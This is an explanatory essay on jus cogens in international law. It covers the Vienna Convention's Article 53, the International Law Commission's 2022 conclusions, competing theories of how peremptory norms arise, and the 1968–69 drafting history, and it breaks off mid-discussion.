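# How peremptory norms of international law emerge and change

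## What a peremptory norm is

A peremptory norm, or *jus cogens* ("compelling law"), is a rule of international law that states cannot set aside by agreement among themselves. The usual examples are the bans on slavery, genocide and torture. States make most international law by consent and may, within limits, release one another from it. Peremptory norms are a small group of exceptions, and some forbid things that states once did openly and under treaty. Lawyers disagree about how a rule becomes peremptory and whether it can ever lose that status, partly because the written law on the subject is only a few sentences long.

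### How states make rules and waive them

International law has no legislature. States make most of it through treaties and custom. A treaty is a written agreement. Under the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, it binds its parties and creates no duties for other states without their consent. Customary international law is unwritten and forms when states generally follow a practice in the belief that the law requires it. Custom can bind a state that never signed anything, although a state that objects persistently while the custom is forming can normally stay outside it. A rule that first appeared in a treaty can later become custom and bind states that never joined the treaty.

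States can usually undo by consent the rules they made by consent. Suppose forty states have a trade treaty that caps the duty on imported wheat at 10 percent. All forty could agree to amend it. Two of them could also change it just between themselves if the treaty allows this. If the treaty neither allows nor forbids it, they could still do so as long as the change does not affect the other parties' rights and duties or defeat the treaty's purpose. If two parties agree that each may charge the other 15 percent, and notify the rest, the remaining thirty-eight still sell their wheat under the old cap and have little reason to object. Ordinary customary rules work in much the same way. In 1968 the British delegation to the conference that wrote the Vienna Convention called such rules "dispositive", meaning that states could contract out of them, and argued that an organized international society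 also needed rules of a higher order.

Now suppose that the same two states agree that one will sell slaves to the other. The agreement is void, and neither state can hold the other to it, even if it suits both governments and they notify whomever they like. It would be void even if they had never signed a treaty against slavery, or had objected to the ban for as long as it had existed, because the exception for persistent objectors does not extend to peremptory norms. Unlike the wheat agreement, which burdens the two states that made it, the slave agreement harms people who had no part in making it, and it is hard to see how the consent of two governments could cure that.

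### The definition in Article 53

The standard definition of a peremptory norm is in Article 53 of the Vienna Convention, which states negotiated in 1968 and 1969. They wrote it only for the purposes of that convention, but it is now used in the rest of international law too. The International Law Commission's *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2022) adopts it almost word for word. The Commission is the United Nations body of legal experts that drafts and restates international law, and its 2022 text, which contains 23 conclusions with commentaries and an annex, is the fullest official account of the subject.

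Article 53 first requires a peremptory norm to be "a norm of general international law", meaning that it must apply with equal force to every state. A rule that binds only two neighbours or one continent does not qualify. Most peremptory norms start out as custom. The International Law Commission allows that treaty provisions and general principles of law might also serve as a basis, but concedes that little practice supports either. In *Buell v. Mitchell* (2001), a US federal appeals court had to decide whether international law contains a peremptory ban on the death penalty. Only 61 countries, about 32 percent, had completely abolished it, so the court reasoned that abolition was not even a customary rule and therefore could not be a peremptory one.

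The norm must also be "accepted and recognized by the international community of States as a whole". This requirement is separate from the acceptance that creates custom. A government may believe that a practice is illegal and still think that two states could agree to permit it between themselves. For a peremptory norm, states must believe that no such agreement can override the rule, and they seldom have reason to say so. Dire Tladi, the South African lawyer who led the Commission's work as its special rapporteur, admits in *The International Law Commission's Draft Conclusions on Peremptory Norms* that there is little practice to draw on. China, France and the United States, among others, had complained of this, though Austria, Brazil and Japan thought there was enough.

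The Commission takes "as a whole" to mean "a very large and representative majority of States", not all States. Its 2019 draft had only "a very large majority"; "and representative" was added at Tladi's suggestion, as Park (2022) reported in *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* on behalf of the committee that settled the wording. According to the commentary, acceptance must extend across regions, legal systems and cultures. The commentary sets no number and describes the judgment as qualitative, so the number of accepting States is not decisive by itself. One State's refusal therefore cannot block a norm, but presumably a whole region's could. Only acceptance by States counts. Canada had suggested including international and non-governmental organizations, but the Commission allowed their positions to be considered only as context for judging what States accept.

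A norm is peremptory only if states accept that "no derogation is permitted" from it. Derogation is an agreement by some states to set a rule aside among themselves, as in the slave-trading example. It differs from breach. A government that tortures prisoners breaches the ban on torture but does not derogate from it, and the ban still binds that government. Derogation is ruled out however many states join the agreement, unless they are so numerous and representative that they could make a new general rule of the same rank. The last phrase of Article 53 allows for this, since a later norm "having the same character" can modify an existing one.

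Italy once called this definition tautological, and the complaint is partly fair, because Article 53 identifies peremptory norms by how states regard them without indicating what a rule must be like to deserve that regard. In its second conclusion, the Commission tried to fill this gap by stating that peremptory norms "reflect and protect fundamental values of the international community", apply universally and rank above other rules. According to Tladi, strong opposition from some members kept the drafting committee from adopting the passage in the year he proposed it. Mathias Forteau objected that neither "fundamental values" nor "hierarchy" appears in the Vienna Convention. Park reported that some members were still asking for the passage to be deleted in 2022, but the majority kept it.

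The reference to fundamental values stayed in, although these values are not part of the test for a peremptory norm. They help explain why a norm has that rank, and evidence of them may support a claim that it does, but proving that a norm protects a fundamental value is neither necessary nor sufficient.

Whoever claims that a norm is peremptory must show first that it is a rule of general international law, and then that a very large and representative majority of states accepts it as peremptory. Evidence for both steps can include public statements by governments, their legal opinions and legislation, judgments of national courts, treaties, and resolutions of international organizations. Rulings of international courts and the work of scholars are secondary aids.

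### The eight norms in the annex

A list attached to the Commission's conclusions contains six prohibitions: those of aggression, genocide, crimes against humanity, racial discrimination and apartheid, slavery, and torture. It also includes the basic rules of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, and the right of self-determination, which is a people's right to decide its own political status.

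The Commission took these eight norms from its earlier work, going back to 1966, in which it had called them peremptory. Its commentary states that it "did not apply the methodology" it had just set out, because doing so would have required a detailed and rigorous study of many candidates. The Commission's history of the project shows that the list depended on this restriction. When Tladi proposed a list in 2019, his colleagues sent it to the drafting committee on the understanding that it would move to an annex and contain only norms the Commission had mentioned before.

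The annex is incomplete even as a record of earlier mentions. It omits piracy and the sovereign equality of states, which the Commission referred to in 1966, and massive pollution of the atmosphere or the seas, which it referred to in 1976. The Commission warns in its commentary against reading anything into these omissions. The list is open, the order of its entries has no meaning, and the Commission did not try to define what each norm covers. A court could not, therefore, safely cite the annex as proof that a norm has met the standard of Article 53. But the annex is good evidence of which norms international lawyers have treated as peremptory over half a century, and for most of the eight it lists, it is probably also a fair guide to what states accept.

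### What the General Assembly did with the conclusions

The Commission cannot make law. It reports to the UN General Assembly, and in July 2022 it recommended that the Assembly take note of the conclusions, annex them to a resolution, and commend them to states and anyone else who might have to apply them. That December the Assembly postponed the matter for a year.

The result was the UN General Assembly's *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2023), or resolution 78/109, which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 7 December 2023. In it, the Assembly "takes note" of the conclusions, the annex and the commentaries, a phrase that in UN usage signals neither approval nor disapproval. It also takes note of governments' comments on them. The resolution neither annexes the conclusions nor commends them to anyone.

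The draft caused a good deal of ill feeling, even though there was no vote on it. Slovakia introduced it in the Sixth Committee, the Assembly's legal committee, as a sensible compromise between views that had seemed irreconcilable. Mexico called it "watered-down" and dissociated itself from the consensus, according to the United Nations' *Upholding Tradition of Consensus, Sixth Committee Concludes Seventy-Eighth Session*. Lebanon, speaking for a group of seventeen delegations, complained that a "vocal minority" had got its way. The group, listed in the UN Sixth Committee's *Report of the International Law Commission*, included Brazil, Italy, South Africa and Switzerland.

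On the other side, China opposed any lowering of the criteria, which it thought should be no less demanding than those for custom. India agreed that peremptory norms rank above other rules but had wanted the list deleted, because some of its entries were ill-defined and the evidence for them unclear. Britain said that the conclusions do not in all respects reflect current law or practice, and the UK Mission to the United Nations' *Explanation of Position* (2023) called the topic "so divisive". These disputes were mostly about how to identify peremptory norms and which ones to name, and much less about whether such norms exist.

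Resolution 78/109 set no date for returning to the subject, and the Assembly appears to have adopted nothing on it since. The UN Sixth Committee's summary of its 2025 debate on the Commission's work covers sea-level rise, piracy, the immunity of officials and several other topics, but not these conclusions. When the Committee opened the corresponding debate on 26 October 2026, its published papers for the item included no draft resolution on them. The conclusions therefore remain expert work that governments have acknowledged but not endorsed. Courts and governments can still use them, but their weight will depend on whether states act as if they are correct.

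### The legal floor and how it can move

Together, the peremptory norms at a given time set a legal minimum that no agreement between states may go below. Three different events can change this minimum, and people often confuse them with one another.

A new peremptory norm emerges when a rule of general international law, whether established or recent, gains acceptance as peremptory. Under Article 64 of the Vienna Convention, an existing treaty that conflicts with the new norm becomes void and terminates, even if it was lawful when states made it. The Commission expressly allowed for new norms to emerge after 2022.

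An existing norm can also be reinterpreted, so that its scope changes without any new norm appearing. In the 2023 debate, for example, Argentina insisted that, in the context of decolonization, the right to self-determination belongs only to peoples under foreign subjugation, domination and exploitation, and not to any human community. If states came to accept a wider or narrower reading, that would change who holds the right. The Commission's test is little help in detecting such a change, because it concerns whether a norm is peremptory, not what the norm contains. Reinterpretation can also be hard to distinguish from the emergence of a new norm. In 1966 the Commission gave the ban on the slave trade as an example of a peremptory norm, and in 2001 it cited the ban on slavery itself. It never explained whether the law had expanded in between or whether it had simply chosen a different phrase.

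Finally, an existing norm can be weakened, so that states may lawfully agree to something it used to forbid. Tladi's first proposal, in 2016, would have ruled this out by defining peremptory norms as rules that permit "no modification, derogation or abrogation". The Commission instead kept the wording of Article 53, under which a norm can in principle be weakened, but only by a later norm of the same rank. An ordinary custom cannot weaken a peremptory norm, because a custom that conflicts with one never comes into existence. A very large and representative majority of states would have to accept both the weaker rule and its peremptory status.

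## Three explanations of how peremptory norms arise

Article 53 makes a norm's peremptory status depend on acceptance by states, but it does not explain why states come to accept the norm or why their acceptance should bind a government that refuses. Most answers are of three kinds. On the consent account, a peremptory norm is an agreement among states, made like other international law but harder to undo. On the moral-recognition account, states come to see that some practices are too wrong for any agreement to make them lawful. On the power account, a rule becomes peremptory because those with enough power to speak for everyone want it to.

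The accounts address somewhat different questions. Lawyers who defend consent mostly ask what makes a norm valid, whereas writers who point to power usually ask how it came about. A norm could be valid because states accepted it, even if some of them did so under pressure. But the accounts are competing historical explanations. For instance, they imply different things about who bears the burden of a new norm and whether it would have emerged if the strongest states had opposed it.

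### Consent

The text of Article 53 supports the consent explanation, since it refers to what states have accepted and recognized, not to justice or conscience. Grigory Tunkin, a Soviet lawyer who sat on the International Law Commission, wrote in 1971 that peremptory norms are "actually created by agreement between States", just as other general rules are. *First report on jus cogens* (Tladi, 2016) cites Tunkin as an example of positivism, the view that law gets its force from identifiable acts of lawmaking and not from its moral merit. For positivists like Tunkin, those are the acts of states.

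Governments value their freedom to make treaties, so a consent theorist has to explain why they would give up some of it. Magallona's *The Concept of Jus Cogens in the Vienna Convention* (1976) offered a historical explanation. States had fought fascism together, former colonies had joined them as equals, and trade and technology had drawn them all into large multilateral treaties. A government with commitments to a hundred others had less reason to make a separate agreement that undermined those commitments. According to Magallona, peremptory norms grew out of these "concrete political interests" and owed little to abstract reason.

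The consent account also explains the ban on derogation better than its critics tend to acknowledge. If each state accepts a rule on condition that the others do too, which Tunkin called the "interconditionality of wills", then each has made its promise to all the rest. Two states cannot release each other from that promise, because they also owe it to the others. Judge Walther Schücking reasoned similarly in the *Oscar Chinn* case of 1934, a dispute about trade in the Congo basin. On Tladi's reading, he traced the peremptory character of a rule to the states' undertaking that no group among them would alter it.

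A promise of that kind cannot be enough. The parties to a fishing treaty could also declare that no derogation is permitted, but the Commission made clear in the 1960s that such a clause would not be peremptory, because the subject matter had to be of a particular nature. Magallona insists that "particular nature" refers only to the importance states attach to a norm for maintaining their legal order, not to any outside moral standard. This reading explains the ban on aggression well, since every government needs that ban for its own safety. But most governments lose little when another state tortures its own citizens, so it explains the ban on torture less well.

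The hardest problem for the consent-based account is explaining why a peremptory norm binds a state that rejects it. Criddle and Fox-Decent (2009), in *Reply to Alexander Orakhelashvili*, present this problem as a dilemma. If consent means the agreement of every state, few if any of the documents that list peremptory norms have attracted enough participation to create one. If it means the agreement of a large majority, the minority has not consented, and something else must explain why the norm binds it. Tladi reports their related objection that if a state's consent helped to create the norm, it is unclear why the state cannot later withdraw that consent.

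Magallona accepts that a peremptory norm does not bind a state that dissents from it, but considers it unrealistic that any state would hold out for long against a rule that suited nearly all the others. That may be true, yet on this view two states that did hold out could lawfully trade slaves with each other, which peremptory norms are meant to prevent. The view is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's conclusion that these norms apply universally.

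Most consent theorists prefer to argue that states agreed to a procedure by which a very large majority can make a peremptory norm, even if they did not all agree to each norm. The practical case for such a procedure is that a system of pure consent can reach agreement only where every affected state benefits, as Guzman and Hsiang point out (cited in the European Society of International Law's *Between Stability and Responsiveness in International Law*). Criddle and Fox-Decent reply that many states, including the United States, never ratified the Vienna Convention and would not agree to let a majority legislate for them. Weil (1983), in *Towards Relative Normativity in International Law?*, notes that France refused even to sign the convention because of Articles 53 and 64, and asks whether other states can nevertheless invoke those articles against France.

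Positivists have two answers available. Pierre-Marie Dupuy, a former student of Weil's, argues that if the will of states makes law, then states can will an international community into legal existence and let it make rules. Orakhelashvili (2009), in *Observations on a Fiduciary Theory of Jus Cogens*, reads Article 53 as making the position of the community as a whole decisive, which lawyers find in universal treaties and General Assembly resolutions rather than by polling each government. Both answers are probably about right as descriptions of how the law now works. Even France seems to have dropped its resistance to the concept of peremptory norms; Tladi cites a 2005 article by Andreas Paulus, according to which France was said to be ready to accept it. But under Orakhelashvili's reading, a dissenting state is no longer bound by its own will, and what remains of consent looks much like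 majority rule. Gennady Danilenko, who defended consent in the early 1990s, was uneasy about this, thinking that a majority able to declare norms peremptory over the objections of others could easily abuse that power.

The problem of withdrawal seems less serious. States can make ordinary treaties with no right of exit, and the last phrase of Article 53 provides a way out, though only if states act together.

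### Moral recognition

If peremptory norms rest on moral truths, as the moral-recognition account holds, a dissenting state poses no problem for the account. Torture remains unacceptable even if a government objects to the ban on it. On this account, the agreement of other states is evidence that they have recognized this, but their agreement does not make torture unacceptable.

The Austrian lawyer Alfred Verdross gave the argument its modern form in a 1937 article on forbidden treaties. He started from private law, where courts refuse to enforce contracts that plainly offend the ethics of their community. Verdross thought that international law must contain the same principle to be a legal order at all. To decide which treaties were immoral, he asked what people everywhere expect a state to do: keep order, defend itself, look after its population and protect its citizens abroad. He considered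 a treaty void if it made these tasks impossible. A state could not validly promise to close its hospitals, for example, or to cut its police and courts until they could no longer protect anyone.

Verdross also held that a state could not promise to reduce its army until it was defenceless. Few readers in 1937 can have missed the resemblance to Germany's complaints about the Treaty of Versailles, and a moral argument about treaties can also serve a national cause. Verdross limited such uses by defining forbidden treaties as those that violated "the ethical minimum recognized by all the states of the international community", a phrase that Weil quotes. Recognition by states was therefore part of the theory from the start.

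Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade gave state consent much less weight. He was a Brazilian judge who served on the Inter-American Court of Human Rights and later on the International Court of Justice, the main court for disputes between states. He held that the ultimate source of international law is a "universal juridical conscience", shared by human beings and not by governments. In a 2010 dissent quoted by Tladi, he wrote that "State consent and jus cogens are as antithetical as they could possibly be".

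In *A Fiduciary Theory of Jus Cogens*, Criddle and Fox-Decent (2009) wanted to give the law moral content without relying on anyone's conscience. A fiduciary is someone who holds power over another's interests and must use it for that person's benefit, as a trustee does. They begin with Immanuel Kant's account of parents, who create a child without its consent and therefore owe it care. A state also holds powers over people who cannot exercise those powers themselves, so it is a fiduciary as well. It owes this duty equally to everyone under its authority. A state that supports slavery denies some of them the capacity to hold rights, and so breaks the terms on which it holds power. On this view, sovereignty never included a power to enslave, so the ban on slavery is not an outside restriction on it.

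Criddle and Fox-Decent derive a test from this. A peremptory norm must meet formal conditions borrowed from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, such as being public, clear and feasible. It must also aim at the good of the people and not of officials, treat people even-handedly, and show concern for their legitimate interests. Most human rights satisfy all of these conditions, so Criddle and Fox-Decent propose a further one to distinguish peremptory norms. Respect for the norm must be indispensable either to people's fundamental and equal security or to the rule of law. The ban on genocide plainly qualifies, and they argue that a ban on public corruption, which is missing from the Commission's annex, does too. The ban on piracy fails because pirates act for private ends and the rule does not restrain the state.

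Orakhelashvili objected that the theory cannot explain why the ban on using force against other states is peremptory, since that ban protects states. Tladi makes a similar point about genocide, which is just as unlawful when the victims are foreigners to whom the government never stood in a position of trust. Criddle and Fox-Decent reply that a state that conquers another people fails to treat foreign nationals as equal moral agents. This is a fair answer for conquest but harder to extend to a missile strike on an empty airfield. The reply also turns a duty a state owes to its own people into one owed to everybody. John Dehn, commenting on their summary when it appeared, thought the family analogy could not support that change.

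The theory also does not explain why norms change when they do. If peremptory norms follow from the nature of state power, then states already had no right to engage in slavery when they traded slaves under treaty, yet the law recognized this only later. To explain the timing, the theory needs to be combined with an account of how people learn moral truths.

One explanation comes from a 2016 paper by the philosopher Michael Huemer, which is about moral knowledge rather than law. Huemer observed that over the past few centuries many societies with different traditions have moved towards what he calls liberal values, which are the equal worth of persons, respect for the individual, and an aversion to violence and coercion. Slavery, judicial torture and wars of conquest, for example, all became much less respectable. If these changes had separate causes, such as economics in one case and politics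 in another, it would be something of a coincidence that they went in the same direction. Huemer thinks it more likely that liberal values are correct and that people can discover this, though slowly and unreliably. If so, peremptory norms might be the moral discoveries that are most widely agreed on.

The obvious rival explanation is that Europe and North America dominated the world over the same period. *Political Constructivism and Peremptory Norms* (2011) quotes the British judge Robert Jennings, who described international law as "indubitably European and Christian in its historical origins". If its values spread by conquest, trade and imitation, then wide agreement on them is much weaker evidence of their truth, because societies did not reach that agreement independently. Defenders of Huemer can answer that reformers often worked against the power of their own governments, and that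 colonized peoples turned liberal principles against their colonizers. How independent the convergence was is partly a factual question, and the answer may well differ from one norm to another.

Lawyers usually object to the natural-law explanation because nobody has the job of declaring what morality requires. Mary Ellen O'Connell, who defends a natural-law view, concedes that judges and scholars now seem to "simply consult their own consciences". The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the treaty text, because natural law is supposed to be timeless, whereas Articles 53 and 64 assume that peremptory norms can change and that new ones can emerge.

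The second difficulty has a good reply. Moral truths may be fixed while people's knowledge of them grows, in which case Article 64 marks when states recognized a wrong, not when it became one. But then recognition, rather than the moral truth itself, gives a norm its legal effect. A slave-trading treaty of 1713 was wicked when it was signed, yet it is hard to maintain that it was void under the law of that time. Asif Hameed, whose 2014 article Tladi discusses, goes further and argues that an existing rule becomes peremptory because legal officials, principally states, *believe* it to be morally paramount. His account identifies who decides but gives up the claim that they must be right.

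### Power

The power account starts from the premise that somebody has to speak for the "international community of States as a whole". Weil feared that if this community acquired the authority to promote some rules above others, a "de facto oligarchy" would exercise it. Knop (2020), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Prosper Weil*, explains that Weil meant either the most powerful states or the most numerous ones, which could impose their own ranking of values on everyone else.

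Weil wrote to warn against this, not to explain where existing norms came from. But the warning depends on a view of how such norms are made, which *In Defence of Relative Normativity* (Tasioulas, 1996) reconstructs from two objections. The first is vagueness. When a norm's rank depends on how much it matters to world order, its content and status become uncertain, and strong or unruly states can bend it to suit themselves. The second, which Tasioulas considers more important, is domination. States disagree deeply about values, so a test based on values will favour whichever states are dominant. For Weil, international law allowed such different states to live together only because it was neutral between their beliefs and bound them only to what they had accepted. Tasioulas points out that Weil largely assumed this and did not show that the older, more neutral law had kept the peace or made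 cooperation easier.

The two kinds of oligarchy should be distinguished because they want different things. Strong states get their way through money, arms, access to their markets or, for five of them, a veto in the UN Security Council. Voting majorities prevail in the General Assembly, where Tuvalu's vote counts as much as India's. After decolonization, different states often held these two kinds of power. Weil gives the example of the Assembly's 1960 declaration on ending colonial rule. The "international community" appeared to treat the declaration's provisions as peremptory, but France, a permanent member of the Security Council, refused to accept that they were law of any kind.

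Knop thinks that Weil worried mainly about majorities, especially newly independent states that used their numbers to pursue what they regarded as justice. The American lawyer Richard Falk found Weil's article nostalgic for a time when fewer kinds of state had a say. More recently, in *The Relativity Apocalypse Is Nigh*, Alvarez has applied Weil's warning to hegemonic states instead, which he thinks exercise power through "soft law", standards that influence conduct without formally binding anyone. In 2011, South Africa told the General Assembly's legal committee that some commentators also saw peremptory norms as instruments in hegemonic struggles.

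Realists about international relations doubt that law has much force apart from the interests of strong states. In a well-known statement of this view, *The Limits of International Law* (2005), Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner argue that what lawyers call custom is often only a pattern that appears when states do what they wanted to do anyway, or when a strong state coerces a weaker one. For peremptory norms, this would mean that states forbid what they no longer wish to do, and that strong states make others comply when it suits them. In *The Emptiness of the Concept of Jus Cogens*, Weisburd (1995) used the war in Bosnia to argue that the concept had no real content.

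In *The Gender of Jus Cogens* (1993), Hilary Charlesworth and Christine Chinkin pointed to a kind of power that Weil and the realists had overlooked. They argued that the list of peremptory norms reflects the lives and fears of men, because men ran the governments and institutions that drew it up. The usual lists included racial discrimination but left out sex discrimination, as the Commission's annex still does. The listed norms mostly restrained public officials. The 1984 convention on torture, for instance, covers only pain inflicted by an official or with official consent or acquiescence, so it normally does not cover a man who beats his wife for years. Charlesworth and Chinkin wanted the category to include sexual equality and freedom from violence, among other things. A contest between strong and weak states, or between a majority and a minority, would not predict the gap they describe,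 since men governed on all sides.

One difficulty for the strong-state form of the power account is that strong states have often resisted peremptory norms. The German lawyer Christian Tomuschat, quoted by Tladi, claims that "powerful States have never been friends of jus cogens", because it may shift influence towards international judges. Tladi also knew of no case before an international court or tribunal in which a state had disputed that peremptory norms exist, even where this would have helped it. For example, when Germany went to the International Court of Justice over Italian judgments that ordered it to compensate victims of Nazi crimes, it tried to limit the effects of peremptory norms but affirmed that they undoubtedly prohibit genocide.

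A realist can answer that strong states lose little by such concessions, because courts rarely apply peremptory norms to them. Christenson (1987) found in *Jus Cogens* that tribunals were very cautious about resting a decision on a peremptory norm alone and that the state practice cited in support of such norms seemed "suspect and fragmented".

More seriously, the power account can explain a norm whichever side it favors. Its proponents can attribute a norm that helps strong states to those states' power, and one that hurts them to the power of a majority. For the account to be worth testing, they have to specify whose power they mean before looking at the outcome, and then show how those actors used it, for example by winning a vote, threatening to cut off aid, or controlling a draft.

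### What each account predicts

The accounts lead to different expectations about four things that the historical record can often settle.

| | Consent | Moral recognition | Power of strong states | Power of a voting majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who bears the cost** | States that agreed to bear it | Whoever profits from the wrong, including states that support the norm | Weaker states and rivals | The outvoted, who may be strong |
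| **When the norm emerges** | After states in every region have accepted it | After opinion turns, even if the practice still pays | When the practice stops paying for strong states, or after they win a war | When new members or alliances change the count |
| **Which wrongs stay off the list** | Those that a large bloc wants to remain free to commit | Those whose victims few people have yet noticed | Those that strong states commit | Those common among the majority |
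| **How states respond to a breach** | Those that accepted the norm protest, and long silence erodes it | They condemn friends and enemies alike | They punish enemies and excuse allies | They pass resolutions, with little enforcement |

What states lose by accepting a norm is probably the most revealing of the four. If states only give up practices that no longer profit them, it is hard to know whether they acted from conviction or convenience. When a state spends money and sacrifices lives to end a practice that still profits it, that is much better evidence of conviction, though researchers would need to check that its rivals did not lose more.

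Timing helps most to distinguish the explanations when opinion, interest and the balance of votes changed in different decades. If a ban comes fifty years after a moral campaign but two years after a group of new states joins the United Nations, a voting majority seems to have produced it. The timing is not conclusive, because the new members may have brought with them people who had suffered the wrong and whose testimony had gone unheard.

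Omissions from the list are harder to use as evidence. A ban on the death penalty is still not on the list, and a consent theorist can explain this easily, since many states want to remain free to execute people. But a believer in moral recognition can always reply that states have not noticed this wrong yet. That reply is convincing only if omissions tend to disappear once the victims are heard. If women gain seats in governments, courts and the Commission, and the gap that Charlesworth and Chinkin described persists, that would count against the reply. If the gap closes, however, a power theorist could also cite the result as support, because the women would have gained power as well as an audience.

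A breach tests the accounts differently, because a state's reaction shows what it will give up for a norm. The useful comparison is between its reactions to similar acts by an ally and an enemy. If it condemns the enemy but not the ally, that supports the strong-state version of the power account. It does not refute the others outright, because a government can sincerely believe that torture is wrong and still be too frightened or too dependent to criticize the country that protects it. It does show that conviction did not outweigh interest in that case.

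### Combining the accounts

The International Court of Justice has never chosen between consent and morality as the basis of peremptory norms. In its 1951 opinion on reservations to the Genocide Convention, which did not use the term *jus cogens*, it described genocide as a denial of the right to exist that "shocks the conscience of mankind". In *Nicaragua v. United States* in 1986, it relied instead on what states and the Commission had said about the ban on the use of force. Both kinds of reasoning appear in the explicit references to *jus cogens* that Tladi counted between 1969 and early 2016, 11 in the Court's majority judgments and orders and 78 in its judges' individual opinions.

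The Finnish lawyer Martti Koskenniemi thinks that this wavering is unavoidable. A judge who appeals to justice must show that the appeal is more than a personal opinion, and the natural way to do so is to point to what states have accepted. But if the judge appeals to acceptance, he or she must explain why past agreement creates a duty. A further agreement cannot supply the answer, because the same question would arise about that agreement too. Each argument therefore relies on the other. Tladi draws on this in concluding that no single theory has yet adequately explained why some obligations are peremptory.

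Koskenniemi's point concerns how lawyers justify a norm. As history, the accounts can also fit together, with each explaining a different stage. People who suffer or witness a wrong persuade others that it is intolerable. Strong states or a large bloc take up the cause, for mixed reasons, and get it onto the agenda of a conference or the General Assembly. Other governments then accept the norm, some because they agree and some because refusing would now harm their interests. Once enough of them have accepted it, a lawyer can apply Article 53. On this picture, moral argument best explains which practices become candidates for prohibition, power best explains which prohibitions succeed and when, and consent makes those prohibitions law.

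Power can also come before conviction. A victorious state may impose a rule for its own reasons, and a generation that grows up under the rule may come to believe in it sincerely. Conviction would then sustain a norm that power had created, and a historian who looked only at the norm's origin would underestimate how hard it had become to reverse.

An account that combines these explanations will fit almost any case, so a good fit is not enough to support it. A useful test is to ask whether the norm would still have emerged at about the same time, with about the same content, if one factor had been missing. The answer will often be uncertain. Where conviction and interest both favored a norm, even a well-documented case may not separate their effects, so it is more informative to look at cases in which a strong state sacrificed a great deal for a norm or was outvoted on one.

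## How states wrote the rule at Vienna in 1968 and 1969

The conference that adopted Article 53 defined peremptory norms and settled how a rule could become one, without making any particular rule peremptory. Some of the strongest Western governments lost votes on these questions, but they won a role for the International Court of Justice that most other states had not wanted.

### From Lauterpacht's proposal to the 1966 draft

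The International Law Commission took up the law of treaties in 1949, and four British lawyers led the work in turn. The second, Hersch Lauterpacht, proposed in 1953 that a treaty should be void if carrying it out involved an act that international law forbids and the International Court of Justice declared it void. Taken literally, the first condition would have stopped states from agreeing by treaty to depart from any customary rule, which they are normally free to do. Tladi explains that Lauterpacht avoided this by limiting the test to "overriding principles of international law", which he saw as a kind of international public policy.

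Gerald Fitzmaurice, who succeeded him, introduced the term *jus cogens* to the project in 1958 to describe rules of an "absolute and non-rejectable character". The Commission debated neither proposal. Villiger (2009), in *Commentary on the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, notes that until 1962 the Commission spent most of its time on the law of the sea and on diplomatic and consular relations.

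In 1961 the Commission, which had been drafting a code (a statement by experts of what the law was), chose to prepare a treaty instead. Aust (2006), in *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969)*, attributes the change to the number of new states, which would be able to take part in writing a treaty. The change also meant that the text on peremptory norms would go to a conference where a former colony had the same vote as the state that had ruled it.

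Humphrey Waldock, the last of the four, presented his version in 1963, and this time the members did debate it. Herbert Briggs, the American member, questioned the Latin term and suggested "a peremptory norm of general international law from which no derogation is permitted", which Article 53 repeats almost word for word. The members disagreed about the basis of such norms. Antonio de Luna of Spain thought this was partly a disagreement about the meaning of "positive law". In his view, *jus cogens* was not positive law if the term meant rules laid down by states, but it was if the term meant the rules in force in the practice of the international community. The members still adopted the provision on new peremptory norms unanimously.

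In the Commission's final draft of 1966, article 50 declared void any treaty that conflicted with a peremptory norm, and article 61 dealt with treaties that came into conflict with a norm that emerged later. The draft no longer mentioned a court. The Commission presented draft article 50 as existing law, arguing that "today" there were rules from which states could not derogate by treaty.

The International Law Commission did not list the peremptory norms in its draft article. Its *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties with commentaries* (1966) gives examples of prohibited treaties only in the commentary, including treaties for the slave trade, piracy or genocide, and offers two reasons for leaving them out of the article. Naming some cases could cause misunderstanding about the others, and even a selective list might have required a long study of subjects that had little to do with treaties.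 The Commission preferred to let state practice and international tribunals work out the content. This was reasonable after seventeen years on the project, but it meant that governments had to argue about peremptory norms without having agreed which rules qualified.

The draft did include a clause allowing peremptory norms to change. According to the records of AALCO, an organization of Asian and African states, its legal sub-committee considered the clause before the conference and wanted to keep it. The sub-committee was concerned that without an express way to modify a norm, other states might read the article in a "rigid and inflexible manner".

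When the Commission asked governments for comments, only Luxembourg disapproved of the article. It doubted that ideas of morality and public policy from domestic law would work between states, since no authority could impose common standards of justice on them all. Others endorsed the principle with varying enthusiasm, and Britain warned that "its application must be very limited". Tunkin, the Soviet member of the Commission, later wrote that the comments of the United States, Britain and France showed they were really against the article. That is probably too strong, but their support depended on conditions the draft did not meet.

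### Who wanted the rule

Delegates from 103 states met in Vienna in March 1968, and 115 states had taken part by the end of the second session in May 1969. More than a third of them had become independent since 1945. Writing between the two sessions, Scheuner (1969) found in *Conflict of Treaty Provisions with a Peremptory Norm of General International Law* that support for peremptory norms was strongest among developing and socialist countries. These countries welcomed a limit on state sovereignty that brought international law closer to domestic legal systems, where some rules outrank private contracts.

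Some of them also had old treaties in mind. According to the United Nations record, Bulgaria had told the General Assembly's legal committee in 1967 that the duty to keep treaties must not protect unequal colonial ones. Bulgaria was discussing changed circumstances, a separate ground for ending a treaty, but the grievance was the same. At Vienna, delegates from Sierra Leone and Cyprus cited self-determination as a peremptory norm, and a delegate from Soviet Ukraine cited decolonization. If those claims succeeded, a government might escape obligations it had inherited from a colonial power or accepted in exchange for independence.

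Cyprus had already invoked peremptory norms in 1964 to contest the validity of the 1960 Treaty of Guarantee. Under that treaty, Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the new republic's constitutional order and reserved a right to act if it broke down. Four years later in Vienna, the Cypriot delegate, Andreas Jacovides, praised *jus cogens* as a "dynamic and living" concept. Turkey, itself a guarantor, objected on principle that the notion was entirely new and refused to support the article.

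Latin American governments mostly spoke in favour. Mexico said the character of *jus cogens* was "beyond doubt", and Colombia and Cuba also supported the article. But Uruguay shared the fear of Madagascar, a former French colony, that a vague and unsupervised rule could "severely undermine" the principle that treaties must be kept.

### The objections of France, Norway and others

Few of the worried governments denied that peremptory norms existed. The French delegate described their substance as "the undeniable expression of the universal conscience", but objected that the draft did not indicate how to recognize such a norm or provide for a court to supervise its use. Norway's delegate asked which rules already qualified and how new ones would emerge, and complained that the draft offered no effective way to settle disputes about either. Germany's delegate compared the draft to a penal code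 that punished crimes without defining them.

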